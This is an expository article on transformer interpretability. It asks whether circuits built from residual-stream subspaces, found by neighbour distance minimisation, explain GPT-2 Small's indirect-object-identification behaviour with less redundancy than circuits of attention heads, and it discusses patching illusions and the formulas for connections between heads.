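# Subspace circuits and component circuits: do connections between subspaces explain a transformer with less redundancy?

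## Attention heads, subspaces and the claim to be tested

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which computations produce a neural network's behaviour by studying its weights and internal activity. Much of this work concerns the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To explain how it does this in a particular case, researchers usually look for a circuit, which is a graph of the network's parts and the links between them that accounts for the behaviour.

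Researchers disagree about what the parts of a circuit should be. Most use components, which are units built into the architecture, mainly attention heads. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, proposed using subspaces instead, which are sets of directions in the vectors that the network passes from layer to layer. They expected circuits of subspaces to explain a model with less redundancy and in finer detail. Judging that expectation requires some knowledge of what an attention head does.

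### The residual stream and attention heads

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. At the start, the vector encodes only the token's identity and position. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score (a logit) for every possible next token. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has long been a standard model for this kind of work, each vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers.

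Most later work takes its picture of the stream from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The stream is a channel between components and does no processing of its own. A component "reads" from it by multiplying the vector by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its output. The components in each layer are a set of attention heads (12 in GPT-2 Small, so 144 in all) and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions.

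A head's work divides into choosing the positions to take information from, and determining what it takes and where it puts it. Leaving out a scaling constant and the normalisation step before each layer, the output of a head at position $t$ is

$$h(x)_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_{OV}\,x_s,\qquad A_{t,s}=\mathrm{softmax}_s\left(x_t^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_s\right)$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$. The QK matrix $W_{QK}$, a product of the head's query and key weights, gives every pair of positions a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and these weights are the head's attention. The OV matrix $W_{OV}$, a product of its output and value weights, fixes what the head copies from the positions it attends to and in which directions it adds the copy to the stream at $t$. A head whose QK matrix favours the position just before the current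 one, for instance, can use its OV matrix to record the previous token at each position.

Both matrices are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 Small, but each passes through a 64-dimensional bottleneck, so its rank is at most 64. A head can therefore read from and write to only a small part of the stream. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) draws the same conclusion. Each such part is a subspace, meaning all the vectors one can build by combining a limited set of directions. Two heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other, and a later head can read the output of one without reading the other's. The directions that define a subspace need not line up with single entries of the vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

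Each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads has up to 64 output directions, for a total of up to 9,216, but the residual stream has only 768 dimensions. The heads therefore cannot all write to mutually orthogonal subspaces, so some overlap between them is unavoidable and may not be meaningful.

### A component circuit: completing a sentence with the right name

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) traces the word "circuit" to a 2020 definition in which the nodes were features, meaningful directions inside the network. Huang and Hahn's meaning is closer to that definition than to the usage of later authors, who applied the word to whole components. What should count as a component is still in dispute.

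The best-known component circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It explains how GPT-2 Small handles indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across more than 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. Researchers still build on both the circuit and the model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes IOI as a standard benchmark, and *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) treats the 2022 decomposition as the canonical reference for composed tasks like this one.

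Wang and colleagues ran the model on an ordinary IOI sentence, but replaced what one head sent along one path with what the head sent when the model was run on a sentence with three unrelated names. If "Mary" then lost most of its lead over "John", the path mattered. They started at the output and found the heads that act on it directly, then the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input. They sorted the heads by hand, using attention patterns and tests of each supposed function, and arrived at 26 heads in seven classes.

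| Class | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by attending to the position after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
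| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The list looks repetitive. It includes three name movers and four S-inhibition heads, and a reader who understands one head in a class learns little from the next. Different classes also overlap. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads attend to different places, yet both supply the S-inhibition heads with the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues changed only that position in the output of the two classes, the lead fell by at least 88% as much as when they interfered with the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. A graph of heads therefore shows two classes of heads where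 a graph of information might show one item.

The S-inhibition heads pose the opposite problem, because their output contains two messages, the repeated name and its position. Inverting the position message took the correct name's lead from 3.55 logits to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Substituting a random name for the repeated one reduced the lead only to 2.45. A node labelled "S-inhibition" does not show this difference. But Wang and colleagues patched all four heads together, so the experiment does not show whether each head carries both messages or some carry one and some the other.

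### From heads to subspaces

Huang and Hahn trained an algorithm, without human labels, to divide the whole residual stream into mutually orthogonal subspaces. In GPT-2 Small, the subspaces they found included one for the current token, one for the previous token and one for the position in the text. They suggested using such subspaces as the nodes of a circuit and the connections between them as the edges. A researcher would find these connections in the weights by checking which subspaces a head's query, key and value matrices read from and which subspace the head writes to.

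They compared subspaces to variables in a program. A subspace for the previous token keeps its role whatever that token is. The division of the stream and the weights do not change with the text, so the circuit would hold for every input. Circuits of individual features do not hold for every input, because different sentences activate different features.

Under "Future Directions" in the first version of the preprint, from August 2025, Huang and Hahn gave a reason for expecting subspaces to be more fundamental than components. It comes to three statements:

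1. Sharing: several heads may perform one subspace connection.
2. Splitting: one head may perform several subspace connections.
3. Payoff: circuits of subspaces are therefore less redundant than circuits of components, and finer-grained.

Sharing and splitting are both clearly possible. Heads add their outputs to the stream, so two heads with the same attention pattern act exactly like one head whose OV matrix is the sum of theirs. And an OV matrix of rank 64 can carry one kind of information into one subspace and another kind into a second. But the benefit of studying subspaces depends on how often heads in trained models share or split, and on whether the subspaces that an algorithm finds are the ones the heads use.

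Huang and Hahn could not answer that question in the preprint, because they proposed subspace circuits without building one. Their experiments concern the subspaces that would be the nodes of such a circuit. In four of their five tests in GPT-2 Small, they took a piece of information that the IOI circuit is known to use, such as the position of the repeated name, and checked whether it was mainly in one subspace. A good result makes subspaces plausible as parts of a circuit, but it doesn't show how many heads contribute to each connection between them.

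The second version of the preprint omits the sentence about heads and connections. The corresponding passage (appendix G.3) still proposes subspace circuits and suggests that subspaces are more fundamental than components, but the reason given is now that "they are designed to be as independent as possible". The passage has the same wording in Huang and Hahn (2026), the text published under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Both later texts still describe subspaces as "better fundamental units to build circuits", and sentences are cut for many reasons, so the omission is not a retraction. But the argument began as a short conjecture about future work, so most of the evidence for or against it has to come from elsewhere.

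Independent evidence suggests that whole components are too coarse a unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five newer models, then disabled them. With one of their two extraction methods, disabling a task's own component circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks; with the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of single MLP neurons were specific to their tasks, but the same neurons seldom recurred across examples of a task. A unit of intermediate size might avoid both problems. These results give Huang and Hahn only limited support, however, because their claims about sharing and splitting concern attention heads, and the circuits overlapped mostly in their MLP blocks, which made up over 90% of the components in some circuits.

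### Redundancy in the explanation and in the model

"Less redundant" can describe an explanation or a model, and the 2025 argument concerns explanations. An explanation is redundant if several of its listed parts do the same job, while a model is redundant if it has spare parts that can replace one another. Replacing three name movers with one connection labelled "copy the name to the output" shortens the explanation, but the model still has all three heads.

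The two senses of redundancy often apply together, so they are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues took the many copies of each type of head as a sign that the model was redundant. To check, they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages from sentences with unrelated names. The lead fell by only 5% because other heads took over. But three heads can share a description without being backups. If each contributes a third of the output and nothing compensates when one is lost, the explanation repeats one description three times even though the model has no backup.

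An explanation can also remove repetition by leaving out parts it should include. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one works. Describing only one circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but would lead a reader to wrongly predict that the model fails when that circuit breaks. This is why Wang and colleagues asked for completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model should still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both.

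"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a reduced IOI circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few marginal members of other classes. This circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. When heads were knocked out, however, the smaller circuit diverged from the model much more readily. Neither circuit is complete, because a deliberate search for damaging sets of heads found large gaps between each circuit and the model. A subspace circuit faces the same test. If an edge stands for four heads but doesn't record which ones, the circuit cannot predict what happens when two of them are removed.

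Whether two heads do the same job also depends on the text. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and more likely to produce parts that look redundant on a narrow subset of the data. Two heads that are interchangeable on IOI sentences may differ elsewhere. In a circuit meant to hold for every input, merging the two is right only if they perform the same connection in general.

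Even if sharing and splitting are both common, they pull the length of the explanation in opposite directions. Sharing puts several heads under one entry, and splitting turns one head into several entries. Suppose a behaviour involves $H$ heads, each head performs $m$ connections on average, and each connection has $k$ heads behind it on average. Counting the pairings of heads with connections from either side gives the number of distinct connections, $C$:

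$$C=\frac{H\,m}{k}$$

The list of connections is shorter than the list of heads only if $k$ exceeds $m$. If four heads all perform the same two connections, the list of connections has two entries. If each head instead performs three connections that no other head performs, the list has twelve entries, three times the number of heads, even though it contains no repetition.

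## How the residual stream is divided into subspaces

The number of connections between subspaces depends on how the residual stream is divided. Huang and Hahn divide it using neighbour distance minimisation (NDM). The method's only input is a large set of activations, here the residual stream vectors collected while the model processes ordinary text. It does not use the weights of the attention heads, so its subspaces may not match the ones that heads read from and write to.

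### Features that never occur together

A model can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap does little harm if the features never occur together. The previous token cannot be both "the" and "of", for example, so a model can fit all its previous-token features into a small subspace with little interference. But a previous-token feature and a position feature occur together all the time, and overlap would corrupt both. Huang and Hahn therefore expect features to fall into groups, with at most one feature active in each group at a time and the groups in orthogonal subspaces.

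They checked this in a toy model that squeezes a list of features $f$ into a shorter vector $x$ and then tries to recover it:

$$x=Wf,\qquad \hat f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x+b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. There were 40 features, in two groups of 20, and $x$ had 12 dimensions. In each example, each group had a 75% chance of containing one active feature, with a random strength between 0 and 1. After training, the model recovered all but 5.9% of the variance in the features. Directions overlapped within a group but were orthogonal between groups, and each group took up five dimensions.

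The subspaces were less cleanly separated in other versions of the toy model. When each group was active only a quarter of the time, the two groups seldom occurred together, and their subspaces were not quite orthogonal. When Huang and Hahn put four groups into ten dimensions, two of the groups overlapped for lack of room. Either could happen in a language model, so it takes experiments to find out whether GPT-2 has separate subspaces.

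### Finding the partition

A partition consists of an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the stream (and may reflect it), and a list of sizes $d_1,\dots,d_S$, which cuts the rotated vector $z_n=Rx_n$ into blocks $z_n^{(1)},\dots,z_n^{(S)}$. Each block is one subspace. For given sizes, NDM looks for the $R$ that minimises the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour, measured separately in each block:

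$$\min_{R}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \min_{m\neq n}\left\lVert z_n^{(i)}-z_m^{(i)}\right\rVert\qquad\text{subject to } R^{\top}R=I$$

Suppose a three-dimensional stream has one group of features in its horizontal plane and another along its vertical axis, and every activation is the sum of one feature from each group. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the activations lie on a few lines, one for each feature in the horizontal group, so each activation has close neighbours. A wrong division might instead pair one horizontal axis with the vertical one. The plane they form mixes the two groups, so the points spread all over it and their neighbours are farther away.

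The loss does not determine how many subspaces there should be or how large. In GPT-2 Small, training settles this as it goes:

1. It starts with no rotation and 24 blocks of 32 dimensions each.
2. For each batch of 128 activations, the algorithm finds every activation's nearest neighbour in every block, among about 410,000 candidates, and adjusts $R$ to shorten these distances.
3. Once 20,000 such steps have passed, it stops every 8,000 steps to estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. It divides the estimate by the pair's combined number of dimensions and merges pairs that score above 0.04.
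4. Training ends when no pair scores above 0.04.

Merging joins blocks that depend strongly on each other. The rotation is meant to make the remaining blocks as independent as possible, and the argument that it does so uses total correlation, a measure of how far a set of variables is from independence:

$$\mathrm{TC}=\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathcal H\!\left(z^{(i)}\right)-\mathcal H(z),\qquad \mathcal H\!\left(z^{(i)}\right)\approx\frac{d_i}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\epsilon_n^{(i)}+\text{const.}$$

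Here $\mathcal H$ is entropy, roughly how spread out a variable's values are, and $\epsilon_n^{(i)}$ is twice the distance from activation $n$ to its nearest neighbour in block $i$. Shorter distances mean lower entropy. Rotating the stream does not change the entropy of the whole vector, so lowering the summed entropy of the blocks lowers total correlation by the same amount.

NDM's loss is only a rough substitute for this quantity. It averages the distances rather than their logarithms, because taking logarithms did not help in Huang and Hahn's trials, and it does not weight blocks by their dimensions as the standard entropy estimate does. Huang and Hahn describe the link as heuristic, but it seems to hold well enough in practice, since the estimated mutual information between blocks in GPT-2 fell substantially during training.

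In the toy model with two groups, NDM recovered the groups almost perfectly, as two blocks of six dimensions. With 400 features in four groups, the result was close but imperfect, mostly because $R$ got stuck in a poor solution.

### Five pieces of information in GPT-2 Small

Nobody knows the true feature groups of a language model, so Huang and Hahn used circuits that other researchers had already worked out. At some points in these circuits, earlier heads have written a piece of information into the stream and later heads have not yet used it. If NDM's subspaces resemble the model's own variables, most of that information should be in one subspace.

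To locate it, they used subspace patching, which replaces the part of an activation that lies in one subspace with its value from another input:

$$\bar x=x_{\text{original}}+R_i^{\top}R_i\left(x_{\text{other}}-x_{\text{original}}\right)$$

$R_i$ contains the rows of $R$ that produce block $i$. The model completes its forward pass from $\bar x$, and the resulting change in its output, $\Delta_i$, measures the effect of subspace $i$.

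Four tests used IOI sentences. In the other input, "Mary" and "John" either swapped positions in the opening clause or were exchanged throughout. The fifth test used sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a number above 32. In the other input, the first year ended in 01.

Huang and Hahn summarised each set of effects with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

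$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\right|}{2S\sum_{i}\Delta_i}$$

The Gini coefficient $G$ is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and $1-1/S$ if one subspace accounts for the whole effect. Huang and Hahn treat values above 0.6 as good. In the test on years, patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, while no other subspace lowered it by more than 5.4. For these effects, $G$ is 0.72.

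A partition could score well on this measure by putting everything in one huge subspace. Huang and Hahn therefore also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and again after dividing it by the subspace's variance instead. They compared NDM with a partition built from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of active features. To build it, they clustered similar features and used the space spanned by each cluster as a subspace. The table lists the coefficients for raw effects, effects per dimension and effects per unit of variance, in that order. Layers are numbered from 0.

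| Information | Place in the stream | NDM | Clustered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | After layer 4, at the token following each name | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 |
| Position of the repeated name | After layer 6, at the second "John" | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 |
| Position of the repeated name | After layer 8, at the last token | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 |
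| The repeated name itself | After layer 8, at the last token | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 |
| Last two digits of the first year | After layer 9, at the last token | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 |
| Average of all scores | | 0.71 | 0.56 |

A random rotation and the stream's original coordinates both averaged 0.21. Principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the activations vary along them, reached 0.38 at best.

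NDM isolates the previous token most clearly. Patching one 64-dimensional subspace changed the gap between the two names by 3.60 logits, while the next most effective subspace changed it by 0.03. The results are weakest at the last token after layer 8, where the S-inhibition heads have just written two messages, the repeated name and its position. The name is spread over several subspaces, with a raw Gini coefficient of 0.50. The clustered features have higher raw scores than NDM for both messages, but not after the effects are divided by dimension. These messages are the best-known candidate for one group of heads performing two connections, so NDM's failure to isolate both of them well is a problem for the splitting claim. Even high scores for both would not by themselves show that the name and its position are in different subspaces, because the Gini coefficient ignores which subspace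 has the effect.

The average of 0.71 comes from the best of 24 training settings, which Huang and Hahn chose using these same five tests. They chose the strongest clustered-feature partition in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, and 22 of the 24 NDM settings scored above that partition. The best NDM score fell to 0.61 when they trained on activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data, instead of the more varied MiniPile collection.

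### Two larger models

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, open models from Alibaba and Google with roughly 1.5 and 2 billion parameters. Neither model has a detailed known circuit to test against, so Huang and Hahn wrote prompts that contradict what the model has learned. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, gives a true sentence about another laureate, and ends "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics".

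Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name leaves the model with no learned fact to recall, but it can still copy the false statement. Replacing only the first mention does the reverse. If separate subspaces handle copying and recall, patching one of them should change the answer when the patch comes from one kind of altered prompt but not the other.

Qwen normally gave the answer in the text about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace from prompts without the learned fact raised this rate to 100%, while patching the same subspace from prompts without the usable statement left the rate of recalled answers unchanged. A 64-dimensional subspace mainly affected copying. Gemma also had subspaces that affected copying much more than recall, or the reverse. With random rotations and the other baselines, subspaces that affected one typically affected the other too.

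This is good evidence that the partition separates things the models process separately, but it is less specific than the GPT-2 tests. Huang and Hahn patched every token position at once, and they warn that a subspace might affect recall without containing the recalled fact. It might instead contain something such as the person's name or a signal that the name has appeared before. In Qwen, recall also depended on a second subspace. Inspection suggested that the 256-dimensional subspace holds knowledge about the name at the current position, while the second holds knowledge that attention heads have moved from other positions.

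### The eleven subspaces after layer 4

Huang and Hahn interpreted a subspace in GPT-2 Small by taking an activation and searching about 1.2 million others for those pointing in nearly the same direction within that subspace. They then looked for what the matching texts had in common. After layer 4, they found the following.

| Subspace | Dimensions | Apparent content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | Current token in coarse form (such as "a first name"), with a little more context |
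| 1 | 128 | Recent tokens, sometimes the exact current one alone |
| 2 | 96 | Almost always the exact current token |
| 3 | 96 | The last one or two tokens |
| 4 | 64 | Whether the current token has occurred before |
| 5 | 64 | The last one or two tokens |
| 6 | 64 | Previous token |
| 7 | 32 | Position in the text |
| 8 | 32 | Topic |
| 9 | 32 | Unclear |
| 10 | 32 | Unclear |

Subspaces 6, 7 and 8 look like variables in a program. But subspaces 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 all describe the last few tokens with slight differences, and together they fill 512 of the 768 dimensions. The partition after layer 9 also has five subspaces for local context, along with four whose meaning is unclear.

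The rule for merging helps explain why so much overlap remains. Because the rule divides the mutual information between two subspaces by their combined number of dimensions, two 128-dimensional subspaces merge only if they share more than $0.04\times256\approx10.2$ nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so identifying a token provides at most $\ln 50{,}257\approx10.8$ nats, and less in real text, where some tokens are far more common than others. Two large subspaces could therefore both identify the current token almost perfectly and still not be merged.

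Overlap of this kind can make a subspace circuit redundant too. If a head copies the current token and its output falls in three of these subspaces, the circuit contains three connections that do nearly the same thing, so the repetition is now among subspaces rather than heads.

The number of subspaces also depends on the settings. Across the 24 settings that Huang and Hahn tried, a layer had from 5 to 19 subspaces. Two settings tied for the best average at 0.71. One gave 11, 11, 12 and 13 subspaces in the four layers tested, and the other gave 12, 15, 14 and 15. A circuit built on the second would have more nodes, though the test scores give no reason to prefer either setting.

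The unclear subspaces may still be useful. In subspace 9, nearly all activations point the same way and differ mainly in length. A 32-dimensional subspace after layer 8 has the same pattern, and it has the largest effect of any subspace when the position of the repeated name changes (2.31 logits, against 0.78 for the next largest). Huang and Hahn suggest that it might be a signal to ignore part of the text, which would be hard to recognise by comparing inputs. Its activations are also very long at end-of-text tokens, which inflates the subspace's variance and probably explains the score of 0.38 in the table.

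### The patching illusion

Most of this evidence relies on subspace patching, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how patching can mislead. Two dimensions are enough for the argument. Suppose the horizontal coordinate of an activation varies with the input but no later part of the model uses it, while the vertical coordinate is always zero but would change the output if it were not. The paper calls the horizontal direction disconnected and the vertical one dormant, and neither plays any part in the model's normal computation.

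Let one input give the activation $(1,0)$ and another give $(-1,0)$, and patch from the first into the second along the diagonal $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt2$ along the diagonal, so the patched activation is

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1)$$

The vertical coordinate is now 1, a value that no real input produces, and the output changes. A researcher would conclude that the diagonal carries information the model uses. Patching the whole plane would give $(1,0)$ and leave the output unchanged, which reveals the mistake.

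Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 Small. The MLP in layer 8 plays almost no part in the IOI circuit, but they found a direction among its 3,072 hidden values that seemed to carry the position of the repeated name, because patching along it reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions cannot affect the MLP's output, which has only 768. When they removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, patching reduced the lead by only 13.5%. Patching all the hidden values together increased the lead by 8%.

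A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the same checks. Patching along it cut the correct name's lead by 140.7%, which put the wrong name ahead. The reduction was 127.5% when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the name movers do not read, and 123.6% when they patched the whole stream. They consider the stream less prone to the illusion because everything that earlier layers write at a position has to pass through it.

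Huang and Hahn reply that they patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and also checked what the subspaces contain. They mainly argue that NDM would not select the diagonal. In the example, the activation's values along the two diagonals both depend on the same horizontal coordinate, so their mutual information is high. NDM would instead divide the plane along its axes, and patching either axis alone has no effect.

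This answers the two-dimensional example but relies on the subspaces being nearly independent, and the five local-context subspaces after layer 4 are not. Patching one of them can leave an activation that represents one token in that subspace and a different token in its neighbours, a combination that no text would produce. The model's response to such an activation may be weak evidence of how it normally computes. Comparing the effect of patching a subspace with that of patching the whole stream, and removing the parts that later heads do not read, would help to test this, but Huang and Hahn's reply does not include these checks for GPT-2.

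The objection is stronger against the result for the position signal after layer 8 than against the result for the previous token. Patching is nearly all the evidence for the position signal, because inspection did not reveal what the subspace contains. The previous-token result is unlikely to be an artefact, because the patching effect is almost entirely in subspace 6 and the matching texts independently suggest that subspace 6 holds the previous token.

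### Is it an illusion at all?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". In their view, these directions are facts about how a network represents information, and the test for illusions can wrongly rule out a good explanation. Their example is a small network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. The third value carries the signal, but part of its direction has no effect on the output, because a rise in the third value can cancel a fall in the second. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing that part leaves only 20% of the patching effect, so the test would label the third value an illusion.

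Their calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the subspace that direction spans, which means scaling it back to length one, and this restores the full effect. The test still fails to separate the two directions, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden space and the supposedly illusory direction also has the full effect once rescaled. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden values swaps the faithful and illusory directions. The question therefore can't be settled using this small network.

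The two groups largely agree on the numbers from the GPT-2 experiments. The MLP direction cut the lead by 46.7% but made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret the second figure as a failure to find anything. They point out that if a model's probability for one name moved between 50.5% and 50.25%, the lead would show a large relative change but the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had already defended measuring the change in the lead in their 2023 paper, arguing that several parts of a circuit often contribute to one signal, so a part that supplies half of it matters even if it cannot flip the answer alone. Their measure is more useful for subspace circuits because the sharing claim is about several heads each supplying a portion of a signal.

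Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the experiments on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one answer, and many directions could do that without representing anything general. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote Wu and colleagues' reply, also co-wrote the later conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) keeps the term "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset.

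Both groups agree that an effect on the output is not enough to show that a model normally uses a subspace. They disagree about what to call cases where a subspace affects the output but the model does not normally use it.

### Searching with a hypothesis

The directions in that dispute came from distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method. A researcher first names a variable, such as whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. DAS then adjusts a subspace until patching it makes the model behave as if that variable had changed. This works only for variables someone has thought of, and optimising directly for an effect on the output makes the illusion more likely. NDM doesn't use the output, and it covers the whole stream, including parts nobody has a theory about.

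DAS is more precise when the hypothesis is right. The single direction it found for name position reduced a lead of about 3.5 logits by 140.7%, or roughly 4.9 logits. The best NDM subspace for the same information had 32 dimensions and an effect of 2.31. The two experiments used different sets of sentences, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that NDM splits this variable between subspaces.

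When Wu and colleagues applied DAS to the individual heads of layer 8, no head could flip the answer alone, and the two most important heads together did so less than 20% of the time. This is consistent with several heads adding to one signal in the same place. Each head may still contribute, but too little to flip the answer by itself.

### Limits of one fixed partition

NDM starts from blocks of 32 dimensions and only merges them, so it cannot isolate a variable that needs only one or two dimensions, such as name position or sentiment. Huang and Hahn acknowledge this and suggest a hierarchy of subspaces, in which a large subspace could split into smaller, less independent parts.

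Requiring the subspaces to be orthogonal is a strong assumption because their dimensions can add up to at most 768. Once those are used up, any further variable has to share dimensions with others. This happens in the toy model with four groups in ten dimensions, where the groups overlap and no rotation can separate them. Singular directions, which come from a head's own weights, avoid this limit because directions from different heads can overlap.

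A fixed partition also assumes that a subspace has the same role in every text. Subspace 4 after layer 4 does not quite fit this assumption, because it marks repetition when an uncommon token recurs and otherwise mostly encodes the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that the signal has a default state, or that NDM has mixed two subspaces. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) drops the assumption of global directions and models activations as a collection of local regions, each with its own centre and directions of variation around it. If this model is more accurate, the best way to divide the stream would depend on the region an activation is in, and a circuit with the same nodes for every input would be an approximation.

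Huang and Hahn trained a separate partition for each layer they studied. Subspace 7 holds position information after both layer 4 and layer 9, but NDM does not link the two. They share a number only because subspaces are numbered by size. Any connection between them has to come from the weights of the layers in between.

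## How heads connect subspaces, in formulas and a worked example

Huang and Hahn proposed reading the connections between subspaces directly from the weights, but they did not write out the calculation. It takes only a few lines, starting from the formula for a head's output. The result shows that sharing works differently for what heads copy and for where they attend. What several heads copy adds up to one total, but their attention scores are not added together.

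### A connection as a block of the OV matrix

Let $P_s$ stand for the rows of $R$ that produce subspace $s$, so that $z^{(s)}=P_s x$ is the content of that subspace. Because $R$ is orthogonal, the contents of all the subspaces together give back the whole vector:

$$x=\sum_s P_s^{\top}z^{(s)}$$

From here on, $s$ and $t$ label subspaces, while $i$ and $j$ label token positions. To keep the first step simple, suppose that the same partition applies before and after a layer, and leave out normalisation and the MLP. Let $o^h_i$ be the output of head $h$ at position $i$. The part of it that lands in subspace $t$ is

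$$P_t\,o^h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\sum_s B^h_{ts}\,z^{(s)}_j,\qquad B^h_{ts}=P_t\,W^h_{OV}\,P_s^{\top}$$

The matrix $B^h_{ts}$ is the head's block from $s$ to $t$. For a 64-dimensional $s$ and a 32-dimensional $t$, it has 32 rows and 64 columns. If all its entries are zero, the head cannot move anything from $s$ to $t$, wherever it attends. A head's blocks are its OV matrix in rotated coordinates, cut into rectangles, so together they include all of the matrix and count no part of it twice. The squared entries of all the blocks have the same sum as those of $W^h_{OV}$.

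Adding up the heads of a layer gives the total that moves from $s$ at position $j$ to $t$ at position $i$:

$$T_{ts}(i,j)=\sum_h A^h_{ij}\,B^h_{ts}$$

This total is the subspace connection from $s$ to $t$ for that pair of positions. Its blocks come from the model's weights and are the same for every text, but the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ change with the text. Huang and Hahn hope for a circuit that holds on every input. A circuit that describes the blocks can do so, but one that describes the totals can do so only if it also describes how each contributing head attends.

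A partition into 11 subspaces, like the one after layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, divides each OV matrix into 121 blocks, and few of them are likely to be exactly zero after training. A nonzero block may arise by chance or go unused on real text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls alignment in the weights "potential connectivity", whether or not any input uses it.

### Why only the sum reaches the residual stream

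In the usual description, an attention layer stacks the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that vector by one large output matrix. This makes it hard to see that the heads' outputs are added together. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that we can slice the matrix into one piece per head and let each head add its own output to the stream, with the same result.

For a given input, the heads' contributions affect the rest of the model only through their sum, and which head supplied which part can't be determined from the sum. If one head adds 0.3 along some direction and another adds 0.7, a later layer receives exactly what it would have received from a single head adding 1.0.

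Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model in which neither head's output makes sense as an answer by itself. The model had one layer, two heads and no MLP, and its task was a bare version of IOI with six names and no other words. It always chose the right name. Write $u$ for the direction of the correct name and $v$ for that of the wrong one. The first head's output pointed mostly along $u+v$ and the second head's mostly along $u-v$. Their sum is

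$$(u+v)+(u-v)=2u$$

so the wrong name cancels. The first head alone would leave the names tied, and a model that Adhikari trained with only one head did give each of them a probability of about 0.5. The division of labour is not exact, since the second head also writes somewhat along $u+v$.

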